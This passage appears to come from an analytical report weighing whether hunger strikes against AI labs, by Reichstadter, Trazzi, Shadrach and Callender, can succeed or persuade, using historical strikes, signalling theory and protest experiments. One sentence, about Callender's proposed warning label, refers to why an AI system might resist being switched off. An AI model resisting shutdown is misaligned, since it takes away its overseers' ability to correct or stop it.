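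Some researchers have studied a narrower set of cases more closely. *Hunger Strikers and Injustice* uses regional newspapers, which cover local disputes the New York Times would ignore, to follow individuals fasting against courts, officials and employers. Many wanted the institution to recognise them as people it had to talk to. Reichstadter wanted something similar when he asked Amodei to meet him face to face. Shwaikh (2025), in *Starving for a Cause*, relied largely on interviews to trace what Palestinian prisoners demanded and obtained between 1968 and 2018. Such studies can show what a concession meant to the strikers, but they can't provide a success rate for hunger strikes in general.

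Even a perfect count would not show Callender's own chance of success, because it would average strikes by prisoners who wanted family visits with a strike for a treaty or a warning label.

### Ireland, 1916 to 1923

In the Irish strikes, republicans and their jailers faced each other repeatedly, so each side could learn from earlier strikes. Republicans had borrowed the tactic from the suffragettes, hundreds of whom went on hunger strike between 1909 and 1914. Parliament responded with the "Cat and Mouse" Act of 1913, which let the government release starving prisoners and rearrest them once they had recovered. Officials could then avoid a death without giving the women what they wanted.

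Hunger strikes by Irish republicans imprisoned after the Easter Rising of 1916 usually lasted a few days, according to the broadcaster RTÉ, and often ended in a compromise or a transfer to another prison. Sometimes the authorities gave in completely because they did not want to create martyrs. In April 1920, according to Century Ireland, a history website hosted by RTÉ, 65 prisoners at Mountjoy prison in Dublin began a fast to demand prisoner-of-war treatment for everyone. Irish trade unions called a general strike in support, and within a fortnight the government had started releasing the men, which was more than they had asked for.

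A few months later the government stopped giving way. Terence MacSwiney, the lord mayor of Cork, died in a London prison that October after 74 days without food. Two hunger strikers died in Cork's prison the same month, and the others there stopped in November, after 94 days, when the republican leader Arthur Griffith intervened. MacSwiney's fast did not win his release, but his death won the republicans sympathy around the world.

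Something similar happened after independence, when an Irish government ran the prisons. Women prisoners went on hunger strike early in 1923, and the government released them. RTÉ reports that successes like this encouraged the far larger strike that republican men began in the autumn, which is almost certainly the one Biggs puts at 7,800 prisoners. Ministers had just won a civil war and thought some of these men were waiting to restart it, so they refused to release them. Thousands of strikers began eating again, two died, and the leaders called off the strike in November. Most of the men got out the following year.

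If about 10,000 republicans fasted in the whole period and 7,800 of them were in that one failed strike, most republican hunger strikers lost, even if most republican hunger strikes won something. Anyone who quotes a success rate should say whether it counts strikes or strikers.

Conceding appealed to the authorities when a few dozen prisoners were fasting and a crowd was gathering outside, but less so once prisoners had learned that fasting worked. The authorities probably didn't harden only to protect their reputation, because releasing thousands of soldiers is a much bigger concession than releasing a few women.

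The strikers' resolve varied as well. Biggs suggests that a striker can use the shame he would feel at surrendering to keep himself going. Todd Andrews, a striker at Mountjoy, remembered the pressure to stand by his comrades as "so powerful as to amount to an order". But this pressure did not hold 7,800 men together, or 30,000 Californians. A mass strike includes many people who would never have fasted alone, and once some of them eat, eating is less shameful for the others.

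Biggs also proposes that hunger strikes make less sense while a government is executing prisoners. The movement already has its martyrs, and the government has shown that it will accept prisoners' deaths, so a striker has little hope of bluffing it. The 1923 mass strike fits this, since it began some months after the civil war executions ended. The women went on strike during the executions, but the government was executing only men.

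Anthropic's managers are in an easier position than either government was, because they have never given in to a hunger striker, so nobody can point to an earlier success against the company.

### Strikes in the street

Two climate fasts in Berlin are the closest comparison to the AI strikes. In both, people who were free to go home fasted over a danger to everyone that no single government can remove.

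A small group of young activists stopped eating near the German parliament at the end of August 2021, four weeks before a general election. They wanted a public conversation with the three main candidates for chancellor before the vote, and a citizens' assembly on climate policy. Most gave up before the strike ended. Henning Jeschke lasted nearly four weeks and finally refused to drink as well. The day before the election, Olaf Scholz promised to hold a public conversation after the vote, and the strike ended. Scholz won and held the conversation that November.

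The second fast began in March 2024, when Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick, an engineer, stopped eating in Berlin, and others later joined him. They wanted Scholz, by then chancellor, to declare publicly that the climate crisis threatened the survival of human civilisation and that the air already contained too much carbon dioxide. Scholz urged them to stop but would not make the statement, and Metzeler-Kick ended his fast in June without it.

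The 2021 activists asked for roughly what Reichstadter would have settled for, and the 2024 activists asked for a public statement, as Trazzi did. The 2021 Berlin strike is therefore the best evidence that a street fast can win a meeting. But Scholz, unlike Amodei, was about to face an election, which gave him particular reasons to agree. Voters might have held a death against him, and he could put off the conversation until after the vote.

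Jeschke's meeting also did little for the climate. He helped to found Last Generation, which blocked roads across Germany from January 2022, so he evidently did not think talking to Scholz had been enough. By the time of the second fast, many Germans were tired of climate protesters. That may have made it easier for Scholz to refuse, but the declaration demanded of him, about the end of civilisation, would also have committed him to far more than a conversation did.

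Street hunger strikes can win more when the problem is local. According to AJ+, New York taxi drivers went on hunger strike for debt relief in 2021. Many had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy taxi permits, which the city had sold at prices that later collapsed. They fasted outside City Hall with the support of their union and several politicians. After 15 days, the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans, and the main lender agreed to reduce the drivers' debts. The drivers were asking the city to repair harm it had helped cause, which officials could do by committing money and signing an agreement.

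### Why one death changed a government

Biggs uses "self-immolation" to mean killing oneself, or deliberately risking death, for a collective cause without intending to harm anyone else. He estimates in *Dying for a cause—alone?* that several hundred people, and perhaps as many as 3,000, have died this way since 1963. Dorjee and French-Griette (2022) cite him for "some 3,000 incidents", but that figure is the upper end of his estimate.

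Very few of these deaths had any visible political effect. Dorjee and French-Griette count about 160 cases in Tibet between 2011 and 2018, and China did not loosen its control. Thich Quang Duc's death in Saigon in June 1963 is the famous exception, and his circumstances explain much of the difference. Buddhists were the majority in South Vietnam but lived under a Catholic president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and they were already protesting about a ban on their flag and the killing of demonstrators. The monks had specific demands and had told foreign reporters to expect something important. Because Diem depended on American money and weapons, photographs that shocked Americans threatened his government in a way that photographs from Tibet could not threaten China's.

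Religion may have mattered too. Biggs's *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012* finds that suicide protest is more common in countries with Buddhist or Hindu traditions, where more people might see it as a sacrifice and fewer as a symptom of illness.

Even so, the monk's death alone did not bring Diem down. The government signed an agreement with the Buddhists within a week but did not keep to it. In August its forces raided pagodas across the country, and it was only after these raids that American officials told the generals they would accept a coup. A more conciliatory president might well have survived. Most people who have died this way since had no comparable movement behind them, and their opponents had no patron to shock.

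Dorjee and French-Griette credit the death of Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, with sparking the revolution of 2011. He had no organisation or list of demands, but millions of Tunisians shared his anger at the police and the lack of work. Nobody could have predicted that his death, rather than one of the many others, would set off a revolt.

### The AI strikes against the conditions for success

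According to the Ohio University page, strikes work best when the problem has an obvious solution, outsiders join in and the strikers are already sympathetic figures. Scanlan adds that even a powerful striker with good press is unlikely to win if political leaders are unwilling. In most successful strikes, the target was also responsible for the strikers in some way. The table gives rough judgements of whether several strikes met these conditions.

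| Strike | Could the target grant the demand? | Sympathy beforehand | Organised support | Was the target responsible for the striker? | What the strikers won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountjoy, 1920 | Yes | Strong in Ireland | A general strike | Yes, as jailer | Release |
| New York taxi drivers, 2021 | Yes | Strong | A union and politicians | Partly, for the debt | Debt relief |
| Berlin, 2021 | Yes, the conversation | Mixed | A small group within a large movement | No | A conversation |
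| Berlin, 2024 | Yes | Weaker | A small group | No | Nothing |
| Reichstadter | The meeting, yes; the halt, hardly | Little | Little | No | Nothing |
| Trazzi and Sheremet | Yes | Little | A few supporters | No | Nothing |
| Shadrach | No, it needed two governments | Little | Online followers | No | Nothing |
| Callender | The warning, yes | Growing worry about AI | Little | No | Nothing by 2 December |

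The strikes that met more of the conditions did better, but knowing the outcomes in advance makes the pattern in the table look neater. Guantánamo is a useful check because the prediction came before the outcome. In April 2013 The Atlantic argued that the hunger strike there probably wouldn't work, since the prisoners had no obvious place to go and little public sympathy. More than 100 prisoners joined. By the end of the year, The Nation credited them with making President Obama take up their case again and send two men home to Algeria, the first such transfers in nearly a year. The prison stayed open, so the forecast was mostly right, but the strike still won the transfer of two men despite failing several of the conditions.

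Of the conditions for success, the AI strikers came closest to meeting the one that the target be able to grant the demand, but that clearly isn't sufficient. It would have taken Hassabis one sentence to make the promise Trazzi asked for. The Berlin strikers also asked only for a statement, and their strike failed.

Public sympathy before a strike is harder to judge. The public was much more worried about AI when Callender began his strike than in September 2025. But someone can fear AI and still think a man who starves himself over it is being foolish. Onlookers can also turn on a striker over something trivial. People mocked Cindy Sheehan, who fasted against the Iraq War in 2006, after she blogged about having a coffee "with ice cream in it".

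Lack of organised support was the AI strikers' greatest fixable weakness. In 2013, 6,000 people marched in Athens for Kostas Sakkas, a Greek anarchist held for two and a half years without trial, and an opposition party took up his case. The government released him on bail two days after a doctor said he was close to death. Neither Reichstadter nor Callender had comparable support. *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* advises strikers to leave long pauses between fasts so that public support can rebuild, and to keep the story from being about self-harm. A movement could plan its fasts this way, but the AI strikes have mostly been individual decisions.

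Anthropic is not responsible for the strikers in the way that a prison is for its prisoners, and organising would not change that. An old Irish custom made people responsible in a different way. A person with a claim could fast against a debtor, and if he died, the debtor was responsible, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). The New York drivers had a claim of this kind against the city. Reichstadter believes that Anthropic is endangering his children, but if he is right, it is endangering everybody else's too, so he has no special claim that the company could settle by paying him.

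## Whether sacrifice makes a warning more credible

A hunger strike that wins no concession might still persuade people who hear about it. Many people have said that AI could kill everyone, but most of them have not fasted over it. If Callender's fast makes his warning more believable, it may do some good even if Anthropic never prints the label he wants.

The fast could make Callender's warning more believable by convincing people that he is sincere or that he is right, but it is much better evidence that he is sincere.

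### Sincere is not the same as right

The economist Michael Spence set out a well-known theory of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how able an applicant is. She can still learn something about his ability from his degree, even if the course taught him nothing useful, as long as less able people would find a degree too hard to be worth getting.

A hunger strike works in the same way only if it is less worthwhile for a pretender than for a sincere striker. Hunger is about equally unpleasant for both, so they must differ in what they expect to gain. A sincere striker thinks he may be helping to save his children's lives, while a pretender gets only attention. Some people value attention a great deal, so a fast is less convincing when the striker profits from it. One LessWrong reader told Shadrach that his fast would persuade almost nobody, partly because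 Shadrach was promoting his YouTube channel and streaming from home instead of turning up outside a lab.

Outsiders also have to believe that the striker really isn't eating. That is harder to check on a pavement than in a prison.

A hunger strike can be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people warn that AI is dangerous and half of them mean it. If 2 per cent of the sincere people and 0.05 per cent of the insincere would go on hunger strike, there would be about 200 sincere strikers and 5 insincere ones. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that one of these people was sincere should therefore be about 98 per cent sure after that person goes on hunger strike.

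The fast is much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that sincere alarm is 1.5 times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 per cent. The 1.5 is a guess, but the ratio should probably be low for an outsider, because people have sincerely feared many things that turned out to be harmless.

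A warning should count for more when it comes from someone with better access to the facts. If a researcher at an AI company were five times as likely to be alarmed when the danger was real as when it was not, the same listener should raise their estimate of the danger to 36 per cent. This would help explain why Coxon's resignation impressed people more than any of the fasts did.

| Belief in the danger beforehand | After an alarm 1.5 times likelier if the danger is real | After an alarm five times likelier if it is real |
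|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

The hunger strike accounts for only about two points of the rise from 10 to 14 per cent. When the man merely spoke, the listener thought he was as likely to be sincere as not. A pretender is no more likely to raise the alarm in a dangerous world than in a safe one, so the man's words alone should have counted about half as much as a sincere person's and raised her estimate to roughly 12 per cent.

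The listener should also consider how she came to hear of him. Suppose ten million people have thought seriously about AI, and that one in a million would fast over it if there were no danger, and 1.5 in a million if there were. She should then expect ten strikers in a safe world and fifteen in a dangerous one. In either world she is almost certain to read about at least one, so learning that a sincere striker exists should leave her estimate at about 10 per cent, where it started. Among millions of people, somebody will be willing to suffer for almost any cause. The number of strikers would be more informative if she knew how many to expect in a safe world, but nobody knows that number.

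Reichstadter's earlier protests over the climate and abortion are excellent evidence that he means what he says. They also suggest that he is one of the few people who respond to many different worries with this kind of protest, so his fast outside Anthropic is weak evidence that AI is a worse problem than the others.

### Eating the mushroom

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has a related theory about why actions persuade people, and he calls the persuasive ones "credibility-enhancing displays". In his standard example, one person tells another that blue mushrooms are safe to eat. The listener has much more reason to believe it if the speaker eats one.

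*Explaining costly religious practices* compares Henrich's theory with signalling theory. It describes Henrich's model of how a belief spreads together with a practice that the belief justifies. People in the model are more likely to copy common traits and the traits of successful people. Researchers have mostly used Henrich's theory to explain religious commitment.

The mushroom example fits hunger strikes poorly. Eating a poisonous mushroom would be a terrible idea, so only someone who believes the mushroom is safe would eat it. Fasting harms the striker whether or not AI is dangerous. It makes sense only to someone who believes both that AI is dangerous and that fasting will help. An onlooker who thinks hunger strikes are useless may conclude mainly that the striker has poor judgement, which is a reason to trust him less about AI too.

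A closer equivalent would be to stop paying into a pension because you expect superintelligence before you retire. This would be much less visible than a hunger strike, but you would benefit only if you were right and would regret it otherwise.

Henrich's point about success may also count against the strikers. After a week without food, Reichstadter was hunched in a wheeled walking frame and did not look like someone most passers-by would want to imitate.

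### Solar panels in Connecticut

*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018) reports a field test of the theory. Connecticut ran a campaign to get residents to buy solar panels as a group, which volunteers in each town promoted to their neighbours. The study covered 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. Organisers who installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than organisers who did not.

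Keen organisers might be more likely both to install panels and to recruit well. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues address this in a near-final draft of the paper. Some organisers had roofs that were too shaded or badly shaped for panels, which presumably had nothing to do with their enthusiasm. The researchers compared organisers on that basis and estimated that an organiser's own panels led to about 27 more installations in the town, with a margin of error from 10 to 45. The draft covers 56 towns and puts the increase in recruits at only 38 per cent, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

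The researchers then ran three online experiments. In one, 200 people read about an organiser who either had or had not installed panels, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to sign up. The average rating was 5.06 if he had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't.

The next experiment, with 399 people, shows that the organiser's panels had mattered mainly as a clue to what he really thought. Participants were also told that they had overheard him speaking in confidence, either praising solar panels or doubting them. Their responses averaged 5.20 when he praised panels and 2.40 when he doubted them. Whether he had installed panels now mattered much less, with averages of 4.00 if he had and 3.60 if he hadn't. Participants were far more willing to follow an organiser who had no panels but privately believed in them than one who had panels but privately doubted them.

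The last experiment, with 1,206 people, tested rarer behaviours, such as replacing a lawn with greener ground cover or buying only second-hand goods. The organiser's example still helped, but less than half as much as in the first experiment.

These results give some support to the idea that actions persuade, but less to the idea that hunger strikes do. If an action persuades by showing that the speaker is sincere, it adds little when listeners already believe that. In the forum threads about the AI strikes, critics mostly thought the strikers were mistaken about tactics or possibly unwell, and hardly anyone accused them of faking their fear. AI executives do face that suspicion, so an executive would have more to gain from a personal sacrifice than Reichstadter did.

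The organisers in the solar study were also asking people to do what they had done, whereas Reichstadter wasn't asking the public to stop eating. The study is therefore better evidence that a fast might recruit other hunger strikers than that it might persuade newspaper readers to fear AI.

### The climate scientist's energy bill

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, tested whether people trust experts who follow their own advice. They asked 3,646 Americans recruited online to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He tells the audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Then somebody asks about his own home. Some participants read that he had a modest house and a low energy bill, and others read that he had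 a large house and a high bill.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher's credibility averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one's +0.07. The same team had found a similar gap in 2016, both among people who cared a lot about climate change and among those who cared less. In the 2019 study, participants were more likely to support the frugal researcher's policy. A second experiment found that a researcher who had once been wasteful could regain much of the lost credibility by changing his ways.

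Part of the gap is almost automatic, because one of the six statements on the credibility scale was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. But that statement can't explain the whole gap of 0.44, because even if everybody had switched from one extreme to the other on it, the average would have moved by only 0.33.

The main comparison didn't include a researcher whose energy use went unmentioned, so it is unclear whether frugality made one man more credible or hypocrisy made the other less so. The frugal researcher also wasn't suffering, since he had a comfortable home and efficient appliances. In AI, the closest match to the wasteful researcher is a chief executive who warns of extinction while building the technology. Protesters outside the labs don't need to fast to avoid that charge of hypocrisy.

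Attari and colleagues also note that their participants were well educated and leaned left, with about 40 per cent calling themselves liberal and 14 per cent conservative. Americans as a whole might react differently.

### Tactics that put people off

Protest can also reduce support for a movement. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people read about protests by movements that included animal rights and anti-abortion campaigners. Participants supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its cause. The main reason seemed to be that they identified less with the protesters.

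The researchers counted a tactic as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. A fast on the pavement is neither, so these results are a bigger problem for the people who chained OpenAI's doors shut. But the reason for the results may still matter for hunger strikers, because most people have never worried enough about anything to starve themselves for a month and may find it hard to identify with someone who has.

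If a fast does make the strikers look extreme, it could help more moderate groups. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical faction made a moderate faction of the same movement more popular, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Reichstadter's fast might therefore have helped Pause AI, which had expelled him. But the radicals in those experiments used tactics such as violence and destroying property, and participants knew which faction was which. Many people who saw a headline about the fast would not have known that Pause AI and Stop AI are different groups.

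No published experiment seems to have tested a hunger strike directly. Researchers could easily do so by showing some people a man fasting outside an AI company and others the same man, with the same sign, eating lunch. Two groups of about 250 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the organiser's panels once participants knew his private views. The researchers would have to ask separately about the man's sincerity and the danger of AI, since the fast might greatly strengthen one belief and barely change the other.

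No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what a representative sample thought of the hunger strikes over AI, or of the marches and blockades. Polls on AI in general can't separate the effect of the hunger strikes from that of the bigger news about AI in 2026.

### What reporters and commenters made of the strikers

Without surveys, we have to rely on press coverage and online comments. Most reporters treated the strikers respectfully. Morgan, for example, describes Reichstadter wearing "an expression of calm concern" and looking almost frail beside a ten-storey building. She introduces Trazzi as a former AI researcher, and ThePrint put Shadrach's universities in its headline. These backgrounds help readers judge whether a striker knows what he is talking about, which they can't judge from the fast itself.

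A sympathetic article is weak evidence of how the public reacted. Editors who thought the strikes were silly probably didn't send a reporter, and a reporter who spends an afternoon with a polite man on hunger strike is likely to warm to him.

Samin had told Trazzi that he would somewhat change his mind if an interview with a good message went viral in the United States. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which announced his documentary, Trazzi lists coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. That is impressive for a protest by two men, but two of the three outlets are British, and the list doesn't show that any interview went viral the way Coxon's post later did.

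Online commenters were harsher. One LessWrong reader thought the strikes had produced some good coverage but found the comments on X and Reddit mostly dreadful. The reader worried that the strikes had confirmed many people's impression that only eccentrics care about this issue, but still guessed that the strikes did more good than harm.

Hostile comments can be a poor guide to what most viewers think. Suppose 100,000 people see a post about a striker, 200 of them comment and 160 of those make fun of him. Then 80 per cent of the comments are hostile, but they come from 0.16 per cent of the people who saw the post. The others may have agreed with him, felt sorry for him or scrolled past. Comments are better evidence of what people talk about when they see a hunger strike. Commenters on Shadrach's channel talked about his health more than AI, which is a bad sign for a protest meant to start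 a discussion about AI.

Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are an even less typical sample, since many of them knew the arguments about AI before the hunger strikes. They can assess the strikers' tactics, but their reactions don't show how the fast looks to someone who has never heard of superintelligence.

The fiercest critic on the Effective Altruism Forum reported the post about Reichstadter to the moderators, because they thought attention would encourage others to harm themselves. They also suggested, admitting the view was cynical, that a fast might really serve to show loyalty to other radicals in the AI safety movement. That seems unfair to Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before. But a sacrifice can impress fellow activists without changing anyone else's mind.

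### Fear without reasons

Samin thought a hunger strike communicates the wrong thing. People who have never worried about AI learn from it that a stranger is terrified, whereas Samin wanted them to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. He accepted that a fast can show how seriously the striker takes a problem. But he thought that people who don't already see why AI would justify a hunger strike won't work it out from watching one, and that the strikers were more likely to marginalize their views than to make them mainstream.

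He also objected to treating attention as a goal, since cranks get plenty of it. He wanted campaigners to rely on their sound arguments and correct predictions, which he thought distinguished them from cranks.

The calculation above partly supports him. A sincere outsider's alarm should change a listener's view only slightly, but a good argument could change it a lot because she can check the argument herself.

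Several commenters replied that people won't consider the reasons for a danger they have never heard anyone discuss. One suggested judging publicity by a few simple questions, such as whether it brings attention, whether the attention is mostly positive and whether the campaigner is lying or breaking the law. On that basis, this commenter thought the strikes were worth doing. Another said that strikers who seemed to be acting on a feeling were at least spreading a more accurate feeling than general enthusiasm for new technology.

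These positions are easier to combine than the thread suggests, because a fast can attract reporters and the striker can then explain his reasons to them. Trazzi used his interviews to talk about recursive self-improvement, so anyone who read past the headline got at least part of an argument. Callender went further and made the argument part of his demand. He wants the warning label to explain instrumental convergence, so a reporter who describes the label in full has to mention why an AI system might resist being switched off.

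The case for getting attention first was also stronger in 2025. By the time of Callender's fast in November 2026, Coxon's warning had been widely reported and Anthropic had described existential risks to its investors. Most people who came across Callender had probably heard that AI might be dangerous, and were more likely to need a reason to believe it than another sign that somebody was afraid. Samin's objection therefore applies better to Callender's fast than to the fasts Samin was writing about.

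### The movement's reputation

A LessWrong commenter who had talked to Trazzi before his fast agreed that it had gotten publicity, but worried about its effect on the movement. People tend to judge a campaign by its most memorable members, and he thought the strikes would make the public associate concern about AI with groups like Stop AI.

Stop AI, whose banners had said "AI Will Kill Us All", was having doubts about frightening people. Morgan reports that Matthew Hall, whom the group chose as its leader in the autumn of 2025, began to move it away from talking only about extinction. Hall told a student newspaper that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". That was his own impression, but it fits what Waite saw outside DeepMind, where many people walked past the strikers looking at the ground. If Hall is right, a fast could convince people that the striker is sincerely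 terrified and so make them less willing to listen.

The commenters also disagreed about what counted as persuading someone. One became more favourable to the London strike after Trazzi reported friendly conversations with DeepMind employees. Samin doubted that those employees had changed their minds, because some people at DeepMind were already extremely pessimistic about AI. He thought it mattered more whether they would do anything differently. He could imagine the strike giving them an excuse to raise the subject with colleagues, which would be a benefit even if nobody's beliefs changed.

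Another commenter thought Samin was too confident. This commenter had reviewed the evidence on large non-violent protests and was about 90 per cent sure that they work, yet he kept meeting people who insisted that they don't. He thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply, but he argued that people's intuitions about which protests persuade others are often wrong. That applies to the strikers' intuitions as much as to Samin's.

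### Showing others that they can act

A fast may do more for people who already believe the warning. The LessWrong reader who disliked the comments on Reddit thought the strikes were valuable partly because they showed that anyone can protest publicly against the AI race. The reader hoped this would build momentum before the situation got worse.

Some direct evidence supports this, since Reichstadter's fast prompted Trazzi's, which Sheremet then joined. Trazzi and Sheremet already feared AI, so Reichstadter didn't need to convince them of the danger. They were more like the Connecticut homeowners, who presumably knew what solar panels were for and were deciding whether to act.

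A few recruits from a small circle of committed activists don't show that the effect reaches much further. Other protests can also show people that they can act. Someone who sees 200 people march to Anthropic's headquarters learns that others are worried enough to protest, and can join them next time without fasting.
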